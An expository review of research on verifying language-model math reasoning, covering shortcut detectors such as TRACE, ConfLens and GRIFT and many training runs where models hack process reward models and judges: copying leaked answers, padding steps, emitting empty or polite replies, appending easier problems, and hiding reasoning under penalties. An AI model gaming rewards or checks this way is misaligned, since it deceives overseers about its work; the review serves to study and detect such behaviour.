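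To avoid this overstrictness in their labels, Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. The first error in a proof is often minor, and a fatal one may come later. Labels for most PRMs stop at the first error, so they cannot distinguish a proof with only minor errors from one with a fatal error later on.

A checker can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. The researchers had another model compare each checker's explanation with the experts' analysis, and gave credit for a rejection only if the two matched. GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs then fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so in about a quarter of its correct rejections it had not properly identified the flaw. This matters much more if someone wants to repair the proof than if the verdict is used only to discard it.

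Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the human labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where a model had rejected an olympiad proof that experts had marked correct.

| Model | Cases reviewed | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

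The sample is small, and the researchers judged the cases themselves. Still, it suggests that published false alarm rates overstate how often strong judges are wrong, while nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless, as the labels implied.

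## How can one tell that the written reasoning did not produce the answer?

If a model copies 1/4 from a note in the prompt and then writes out the division by 16, even a perfect judge should pass it, because the written argument is sound. Detecting the copying requires evidence from outside the written solution, such as what the model answers when interrupted, how confident it is at each point, or how its parameters respond to the solution. Researchers have built detectors using each of these kinds of evidence, and tested them mostly on models they had trained to use a loophole.

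### Making cases where the truth is known

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need solutions for which they know whether the model took a shortcut. Wang and colleagues produced them by planting the leaked answer and the faulty grader described earlier. In one problem with a leak, the prompt starts with "24." and then asks how many of the triangles formed by a cube's corners are irregular. The 24 looks like a problem number but is the answer. The researchers trained small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on 24,379 such problems. The prompt told the models to solve each problem without cheating, but they still learned to copy the answer.

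One model trained with the faulty grader, which rewards any negative number, worked out that n = 22 and then answered −22. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grader that accepts any multiple of 5.

Only the leak produces correct answers that the model did not work out itself. The answer −22 is wrong, and a working grader would reject it. Experiments with faulty graders therefore show whether a detector can catch a model exploiting its grader, but they provide little evidence about solutions that have correct answers and unsound reasoning.

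Researchers label the solutions by removing the loophole. If the loophole is a faulty grader, they regrade the same answer with a correct one. If it is a leaked answer, they have to run the model again on a changed prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked answer, while Wang and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one, which is a stricter test.

| What the model does | Label if the leak is removed | Label if the leak is replaced by a wrong answer |
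|---|---|---|
| Cannot solve the problem and copies | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Could solve the problem but copies | Faithful | Shortcut |
| Solves the problem and ignores the leak | Faithful | Faithful |

Both versions judge a solution by what the model does on another attempt, so chance affects the result. If a model ignores the leak and solves a certain problem on 60% of its attempts, a single rerun would wrongly label 40% of its correct solutions as shortcuts.

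An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that labelling a solution as a shortcut can be debatable. The problem is to find how many of 93 students take only mathematics, if 70 take mathematics, 54 take a language and everyone takes at least one. With the answer leaked, the model calculated that 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 take both and that 70 − 31 = 39 take only mathematics. Without the leak, it again derived 39, but then wrote that "the closest and most fitting answer would be 28", given the options typical of such problems, although this problem had no options. The researchers label the solution with the leak as a shortcut because the model failed without it. Yet the derivation is sound, and the model could clearly produce it unaided. Training seems to have damaged the model's tendency to keep the answer it derives.

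### Interrupting the model

Wang and colleagues' detector, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), relies on the fact that copying an answer is usually easier than deriving it. A model that copies should therefore be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written derivation gets there. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points, for example after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length.
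2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model must answer immediately.
3. Sample five answers at each cut and calculate their average reward.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve (AUC).
5. Flag the solution if this area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

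With five equally spaced cuts and average rewards r₀ to r₄, joining the points by straight lines gives

area = (r₀/2 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄/2) / 4

Here are two invented solutions that both end with the right answer.

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Derived answer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

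If the untrained model's average were 0.5, TRACE would flag only the copied answer.

Step 3 uses the reward from training, even if the grader is faulty. If the grader wrongly accepts negative numbers, a model that has learned to exploit this may give a different negative number at every cut. All of them earn the reward, so the area is large. Comparing the early answers with the final one would miss the exploit because the answers differ.

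The threshold in step 5 depends on the assumption that, before training, a model succeeds mainly on the problems it finds easiest, where it should need little reasoning. If it later succeeds on harder problems with even less reasoning, Wang and colleagues treat that as a sign of a shortcut. They also assume that the model doesn't use the loophole before training. If it does, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss more cases.

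In another example, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight, starting and finishing on the same white square. It earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and gives up one carrot for every move, and the problem asks for the most it can have at the end. The colour of its square changes with every move, so it earns two carrots and gives up two in each pair of moves, and the answer is 0. The model calculated that the horse earns 128 carrots and gives up 126, leaving 2. It then wrote that it needed to check whether this was possible, and concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse always gives up more than it earns. The problem number, 0, had leaked the answer, and the model adjusted its argument to fit it, although the text reads like self-correction.

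### Compared with judges that read the text

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which they prompted to look for signs of hacking and which was much larger than the models it was judging. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 at detecting shortcuts by a 3-billion-parameter model, while the judge levelled off near 0.7. TRACE also outperformed the judge when only about a quarter of the training problems had leaks, and its F1 soon rose above 0.8. This second test is closer to real training data, where a flaw may affect only one source.

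The judge mostly relied on finding logical errors, like the one in the carrot solution. It did worse on larger cheating models, because they wrote better derivations. A larger judge did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters made little difference.

These comparisons probably underestimate what a good judge can do. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and gave it only the response, without the problem, so it couldn't see the leak or check the derivation against the problem's conditions. It scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on mathematics with leaked answers. If half the solutions had been shortcuts, flagging every solution would have scored 0.67. Neither study tested a judge as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught nearly all the unsound solutions in the study by Yuan and colleagues. A better judge would catch more of the broken derivations, but it would still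 miss shortcuts whose written derivations are sound.

A judge is more likely to detect a shortcut when using it takes some work. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues openly labelled the leaked answer as correct but replaced the number with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn this shortcut, though they eventually earned almost the full reward. The large judge could spot the shortcut because models had to write out the calculation, but it had much more trouble when they could simply copy the number.

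The researchers also used TRACE to look for a loophole rather than for individual cheats. They sorted solutions into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. But the researchers had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning", so this did not test whether it could find an unknown flaw. The scores did help, since the language model failed to find the leak when the researchers grouped the solutions by the judge's verdicts.

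### Measuring commitment without an answer key

TRACE has to sample several early answers at every cut and needs a grader to score them. Zhang and colleagues' ConfLens instead measures how sure the model is of its answer after each step of the reasoning. As with TRACE, a solution's score is the area under the curve, here the confidence curve, so a solution scores high if the model is sure of its answer early.

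The result depends heavily on how one measures confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried five measures on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-3B. They tested a leaked problem number, a faulty grader and an open hint, which read "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the correct answer. For the open hint, they used a model they had not trained to cheat. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut solution scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

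| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Leaked problem number | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model predicts whether its answer will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Model rates its confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

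Measuring the probability of the correct answer works very well for detecting leaks but fails with a faulty grader, because the model is then working toward a wrong answer. Measuring agreement among samples works in all three settings but is slow.

Asking a model how confident it is mostly fails, and is a bad substitute for measuring when it settles on an answer. Five of the six figures are below 0.5, which means that the models usually reported less confidence when they took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately understates what it can do. The prompts suggest a simpler explanation, that a model shown only the start of a poor derivation may rate it low because it is poor. Both prompts asked the model to assess unfinished reasoning, and the one that requested a rating from 0 to 100 did not include the problem.

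The entropy measure, called the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), avoids asking. After each reasoning step, it forces the model to begin an answer and looks at the probabilities for the next token, the word or fragment of text that the model would write first. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the confidence is −H. If four tokens are equally likely, H is log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H falls to about 0.17. The calculation needs neither the correct answer nor the model's eventual answer, so it works whichever way the shortcut leads.

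It is also much faster than TRACE. The table shows F1 on problems with leaked problem numbers and the average time per solution in mathematics.

| Model | Judge, F1 | TRACE, F1 | ConfLens with entropy, F1 | TRACE, seconds | ConfLens, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 3.82 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.588 | 0.850 | 0.892 | 4.15 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.602 | 0.937 | 0.890 | 3.93 | 0.26 |

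ConfLens is about as accurate as TRACE here and 11 to 15 times as fast. Both do worse with the professor's hint, where ConfLens's F1 ranges from 0.73 to 0.79.

The score needs no answer key, but Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-offs for both ConfLens and TRACE that gave the best F1 on labelled examples. Someone looking for an unknown loophole would have no such examples. The entropy also covers only the first token, so if a model writes numbers digit by digit, it can be the same whether the model is sure that the answer is 48 or only that it starts with 4.

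Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models that grade whole responses detect shortcuts. Among the mathematics solutions these models accepted, the share with faithful reasoning was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share with correct answers. Adding a sentence to the flagged solutions, warning that the text probably did not match the model's internal decision-making, made the reward models accept more faithful solutions. A plain warning worked better than one that gave a probability.

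### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, examine the model's parameters instead of its early answers. Training adjusts parameters by following a gradient, the direction of change that would make a given text more probable. The researchers hypothesize that copying and solving involve different internal computations, so solutions produced in these two ways would change the parameters in different directions.

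Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Find the five layers of the network that change the model's internal representation of the solution most.
2. Attach a small set of extra parameters to those layers and calculate the gradient for these alone.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by a random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the solution's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints of many solutions into two clusters.
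5. Have an expert read the 16 solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert. If d⁺ is the squared distance from a fingerprint to the centre of the clean cluster and d⁻ the squared distance to the centre of the hacking cluster, the hacking score is

S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))

A fingerprint with d⁻ = 0.2 and d⁺ = 0.9 would score about 0.67, so it probably belongs to a hack.

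The GRIFT experiments used the same leaked mathematics answers as the TRACE experiments, but focused on the period when the model was still learning to copy them. The table shows how GRIFT performed as training went on. The last two columns give the share of solutions in each cluster that were clean according to the test with a wrong hint.

| Training step | F1 | Clean solutions in the "clean" cluster | Clean solutions in the "hacking" cluster |
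|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 47% | 4.5% |

In the early steps, TRACE scored at most 0.53 and a text-reading judge at most 0.43. TRACE did much better in the original experiments, but those used models that had already learned to rely on the leak. Zhang and colleagues also found shortcuts harder to detect when a model was only starting to use them. GRIFT therefore seems most useful early on, when there is still time to intervene, but about a third of the solutions in its hacking cluster were clean at that stage.

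By step 20, 92% of the solutions were hacks and GRIFT had become useless. Flagging every solution would then have scored an F1 of about 0.96. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks instead of separating them from the few clean solutions.

GRIFT also needs an expert to read the text and label the clusters. This works if enough of the hacks contain visible inconsistencies. If every copied answer came with a flawless derivation, GRIFT might still separate the hacks from the genuine solutions, but the expert could not tell which cluster was which.

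To see whether detection helps in practice, the researchers stopped training at step 10, sampled solutions with correct answers, and removed those that a detector flagged as hacks. They then trained the model to imitate the rest. Each figure below is the share of 440 test problems that the model solved correctly without relying on the leak.

| Training | Genuinely correct |
|---|---|
| Continued with the leak | 5.7% |
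| Stopped at step 10 | 30.5% |
| Imitation of randomly chosen solutions | 32.0% |
| Imitation of solutions chosen by TRACE | 35.0% |
| Imitation of solutions chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% |
| No leak from the start | 48.4% |

GRIFT picked cleaner solutions than TRACE: 88% of its picks passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% of TRACE's. But the final difference between them is only about nine test problems. Stopping before the model relied fully on the leak mattered much more than the choice of detector, and none of the filters came close to fixing the data.

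One experiment used AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic problems, with no planted loophole, though a model could still earn the reward by guessing among the options. GRIFT's F1 was around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the judge. GPT-5 labeled the solutions by reading them and deciding whether the logic held, so the experiment measured how well gradients detect unsound reasoning rather than unfaithful reasoning. Of these results, it is the most relevant to mathematical solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, although guessing one of a few options is easier than guessing the answer to an open question.

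### Honest early answers and late mistakes

A model can reach an answer early without copying it. Asked for 7 × 8, a model can answer 56 at once, so it earns the full reward wherever its reasoning is cut off. It therefore gets the highest possible TRACE score, even if it then writes out 7 × 8 = 7 × 10 − 7 × 2. Wang and colleagues accept that their method suits only problems where the model needs written reasoning. They also warn that models may learn to keep writing after they can already give the answer, which would raise the score on every problem. They suggest measuring this increase on problems known to have no loophole, but they did not test this.

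A threshold set before training could also flag real progress, because a model that honestly improves may easily solve problems that used to need a page of working. This did not happen in the experiments, where the scores of models trained without a loophole stayed flat or fell. It might happen with longer training of stronger models.

Even when a detector correctly finds that the answer came first, the argument may be good. Mathematicians often guess a result and then prove it. The order doesn't matter if the aim is a proof that others can rely on, but it does if the aim is to find out whether the model could have solved the problem without help.

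The opposite error, passing an unsound solution, is more serious when the aim is to find unsound reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s may not be able to give the answer until it has done so. If its average rewards at the five cuts were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 1, the area would be only 0.19, less than for the honest derivation in the earlier example. TRACE would pass the solution, and ConfLens probably would too. The same goes for a solution that divides by x without checking that x is not 0, or assumes partway through that a triangle is equilateral. Such reasoning can be faithful, in that it produced the answer, even though it is unsound. These methods may still catch Miracle Steps, if the model could give a memorized answer from the start. Measuring how early a model can give the answer therefore can't replace a judge that checks the argument.

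The methods also need more access than an ordinary user has, so developers can run them on their own models but outsiders often can't. TRACE requires control over where the reasoning stops, ConfLens requires next-token probabilities, and GRIFT requires the model's parameters. GRIFT is also slow, averaging 2.82 minutes per solution in the researchers' own measurements.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and from loopholes that are very easy to use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect real loopholes to be subtler. A shortcut that takes several steps to exploit would delay the point in the reasoning at which the model can give its answer, making the shortcut look more like real problem-solving.

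### Reasoning that never reaches the page

TRACE and ConfLens work best when a model cannot solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, a condition that is becoming less common. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

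The ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to improve with general progress. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that it improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

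A larger model may be able to solve a competition problem without writing anything down, as a smaller one can with 7 × 8. TRACE would then give it a high score whether it had copied the answer or worked it out silently. A judge would also find it harder to spot a leak disguised as a short calculation, because the model would no longer need to write the calculation down. Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one would still distinguish the two cases, since a model that copies should change its answer and one that solves the problem silently should not. But only someone who already knows where the leak is can run this test.

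## Can a model learn to pass a process check without reasoning better?

It can. The error rates given so far come from models that were not rewarded for passing the check. When the check supplies the training reward, a model learns to produce whatever the check scores highly, whether or not its reasoning improves. In published training runs, models have learned to split easy sums into dozens of steps, to append a problem they could already solve, and to stop after one harmless sentence. Some of these models earned nearly the full reward while answering almost no problems correctly.

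### How step scores become a reward

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and how researchers combine those scores largely determines which trick works. Consider three invented responses to a hard problem. The honest one has two good steps and a doubtful one, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The padded one has a doubtful step that also scores 0.4 and ten trivial steps that score 0.95 each. The empty one is a one-sentence promise to work carefully, which scores 0.99.

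| Rule | Honest | Padded | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding the scores makes padding by far the best choice. With the mean, padding still beats honest work, and the empty response beats both. The minimum removes the benefit of padding, because easy steps can't raise the lowest score, but the empty response still wins. The product puts padding slightly below honest work, but the empty response wins again. Checking the final answer would reject the empty response, which doesn't contain one, but would not separate padding from honest work if both reached the same answer.

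How much a model gains from an empty response also depends on the problem's difficulty. On an easy problem, an honest solution might score 0.98 at every step, so under the minimum rule an empty response gains almost nothing. On a problem beyond the model's ability, nearly every real attempt contains a low-scoring step, so the safest response is one that makes no mathematical claims.

### Adding the scores

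Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards from that point on. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this convention is the main reason training on PRM scores goes wrong. The paper's PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows its scores for a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the work, and the other six carry it out. The third column gives the sum of the scores from each step to the end, and the last gives the credit under the paper's alternative, a softened version of the minimum.

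| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the three planning steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM rated as good. The model can therefore raise its reward by planning without ever solving anything. With the minimum, all nine steps become less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first wrong step.

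Cheng and colleagues tested both rules by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers point out that learning a high-scoring pattern isn't always bad, since some patterns, such as backtracking and checking one's work, help.

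### Averaging the scores

An average removes the reward for sheer length, but easy steps can still dilute a bad one. In *ScalePRM*, the reward model gives a verdict on each step and then a yes or no on the whole solution. One of the rewards that the researchers tried combined the two:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under this reward, the model learned to break simple operations such as additions into several steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The training reward kept rising, but test accuracy was the lowest of the four reward designs compared.

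Adding steps to a solution can give it a large advantage under GRPO even when it barely raises the reward. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only 0.4 × (38/39 − 18/19), or about 0.01. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If fifteen of sixteen solutions earn the same reward and the other earns 0.01 more, that solution gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would get for being the only one with the correct answer.

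Another design in the same paper had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. Each correct step in a solution with K steps earned 1/K, and the method compared steps across all the solutions in a group. A correct step therefore earned 0.05 in a twenty-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour for a different reason. Their method compares solutions by subtracting a baseline from their scores. At first they subtracted the other solutions' average score per step from each step's score, so solutions with more steps lost more. For example, if two solutions each total 0.6 and the average is 0.1 per step, a solution with three steps ends up with 0.3 and one with six ends up with 0. The model eventually wrote a single, extremely long step, which defeats the purpose of checking each step. Calculating the baseline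 per token instead avoided this.

A third ScalePRM design used the step verdicts more selectively, giving no credit to wrong steps in successful solutions and no blame to correct steps in failed ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions again grew longer. The reward model judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, so the selection had little effect.

### Taking the lowest score

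Under Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t comes no later than the worst step, and 0 otherwise

where r is a step's score and n the number of steps. In practice they weight each score by exp(−r/T) with T = 0.1. A step that scores 0.4 then counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one that scores 0.9.

This worked well for a while. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for the same model rewarded only for final answers. On MATH-500, it needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the collapse around step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to respond to problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.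 Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed in this way. A PRM of this type scores each step without access to later steps, so a polite sentence looks like the harmless start of a solution.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got the same result with a different PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using the PRM's lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

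The labels used to train a PRM affect how it fails. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs trained on the same solutions. One learned from the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The other learned, without those labels, to predict the first error that a language model scored as most plausible when judging about 13 solutions together. The researchers then used each PRM as a reward under the minimum rule.

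With the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed into empty responses in fewer than 50 training steps. The learning rate was twice what Cheng and colleagues had used when training on a PRM alone, which may explain why the collapse happened much sooner. The same model completed all 532 steps with the unsupervised PRM, showed no sign of hacking, and then scored slightly higher than a model rewarded for final answers.

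The unsupervised PRM could also be exploited. After about 100 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, began writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3. The PRM scored openings like this between 0.94 and 0.99. This is a milder failure than an empty response because the step is true and relevant, but both leave the problem unsolved.

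To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, the researchers trained a third in the ordinary way, using labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. The empty responses disappeared, and the model instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method, although the researchers don't know which property of the labels helps. Accuracy alone doesn't explain it, because the unsupervised PRM had an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, while the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained had 57.5. The two are built on different language models, but the comparison suggests that a PRM's ability to find errors in ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how reliable it is as a reward.

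The obvious remedy for empty responses is to check some answers as well. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct answers on 800 of their 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Most of that rise came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of only 0.6 points. Two other models improved more evenly across the benchmarks.

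*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, however, reports that combining the human-labelled PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems failed to prevent hacking in any of three models. The smallest model collapsed earlier than it did without the answer checks. An empty response still earned a high reward on the other 90% of problems. The researchers simply added the two rewards, and suggest that different weights or more answers might help.

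An answer check also misses some kinds of degenerate text. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, and the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still ended in the correct answer. The PRM didn't penalise them either, because nothing like them had appeared in its training data. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps of the first such solutions. When the researchers used a repetition detector to withhold the reward, the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed. Penalising suspicious reasoning carries a similar risk. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can teach a model to hide that reasoning while it continues to hack the reward.

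### Using only the last score

Some PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, given everything written so far. The last score then covers the whole solution, so there is no need to average the scores or take their minimum. Tiwari and colleagues used the last score when they trained on Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with the same small model and AIME problems as before. The model learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics instead of empty responses, which would presumably score badly because they bring the problem no closer to a solution. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the thirty problems.

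This was a hard test because a model of this size can solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with, which left little sound reasoning for the reward to reinforce. Even so, a PRM that recognised unsound reasoning would have kept the reward low.

Before the training experiments, Tiwari and colleagues tested how PRMs react to controlled changes in existing solutions. They had GPT-4o make the changes and measured the average effect on the score, which runs from 0 to 1. A good PRM's score should stay the same after the first three changes in the table and drop sharply after the next two.

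| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the wording tests. The Qwen PRM also detected most of the mismatched numbers and unfounded assumptions, although many solutions with an inserted assumption kept their high scores. Inserted assumptions barely changed the Skywork PRM's scores. The researchers also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which PRM detected the mismatch.

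From these results, one would expect wording to have little influence on training. The researchers checked by rewording the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Under the Skywork PRM, the average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the improvement came from phrases that the PRM rewards. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy hardly changed, so much of it may come from other features that raise the score, such as a more elaborate argument, rather than from better reasoning.

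Rewording lowered the score of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, but lowered the score of the trained model's solutions by 0.17. The first figure comes from a larger version of the Skywork PRM, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the contrast illustrates why a test on existing solutions can be falsely reassuring. Existing solutions vary for reasons unrelated to the PRM, whereas training favors the particular phrases that raise the PRM's score.

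Tiwari and colleagues recommend adversarial training, in which a PRM learns from corrupted solutions like those in their tests. This should help with the kinds of corruption in the training set, but a policy could learn to exploit others. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the PRM on the policy's latest output, so that the training data at least includes the tricks currently in use. Neither group tested its proposal. A third idea, also untested, is to combine PRMs with different weaknesses. The sentence that got the maximum score from the Qwen PRM would probably not get a high score from a PRM that estimates the chance of success.

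### Giving one verdict on the whole solution

A judge, or a PRM that writes out its reasons, can read the complete solution before deciding. This avoids combining step scores, but the model can still learn what earns a high score from the judge. In the simplest ScalePRM design, the reward was the final yes or no. Models soon learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem they could solve, which the reward model then graded instead, giving full marks. With reward models that judged each solution step before the verdict, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

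Simple layout rules stopped this. A response earned the reward only if it contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With these rules and a reward model that explained its verdict on each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from the answer key. Training against a process check can therefore improve accuracy, even without known answers. The explanations seem to help, since the average on three of the benchmarks was 41.1% with them and 34.0% without.

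Rules about layout don't catch a wrong solution that looks right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which answered 33% of held-out problems correctly before training. The last two columns give the share of its answers that the judge accepted.

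| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accepted before training | Accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% | 88% |

Wang trained twelve combinations of model and judge. Acceptance rose in all eleven for which he recorded it, but average accuracy never improved by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve. Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and collapsed under the weakest ones. Most of the accepted wrong answers Wang examined were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

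Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy under the best judge may therefore be due more to the short training than to the judge, but the drops to 2% and 9% are clearly due to the judges.

Accuracy on the training problems would have been misleading. It rose early in eleven of the twelve combinations, by as much as 23 points in the cases Wang checked, because the model's random samples became more like its most likely answer. That answer was barely more accurate than before.

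Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers in the end. Let F₀ be the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts before training and F the share it accepts late in training. Wang measures the depth of hacking as

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

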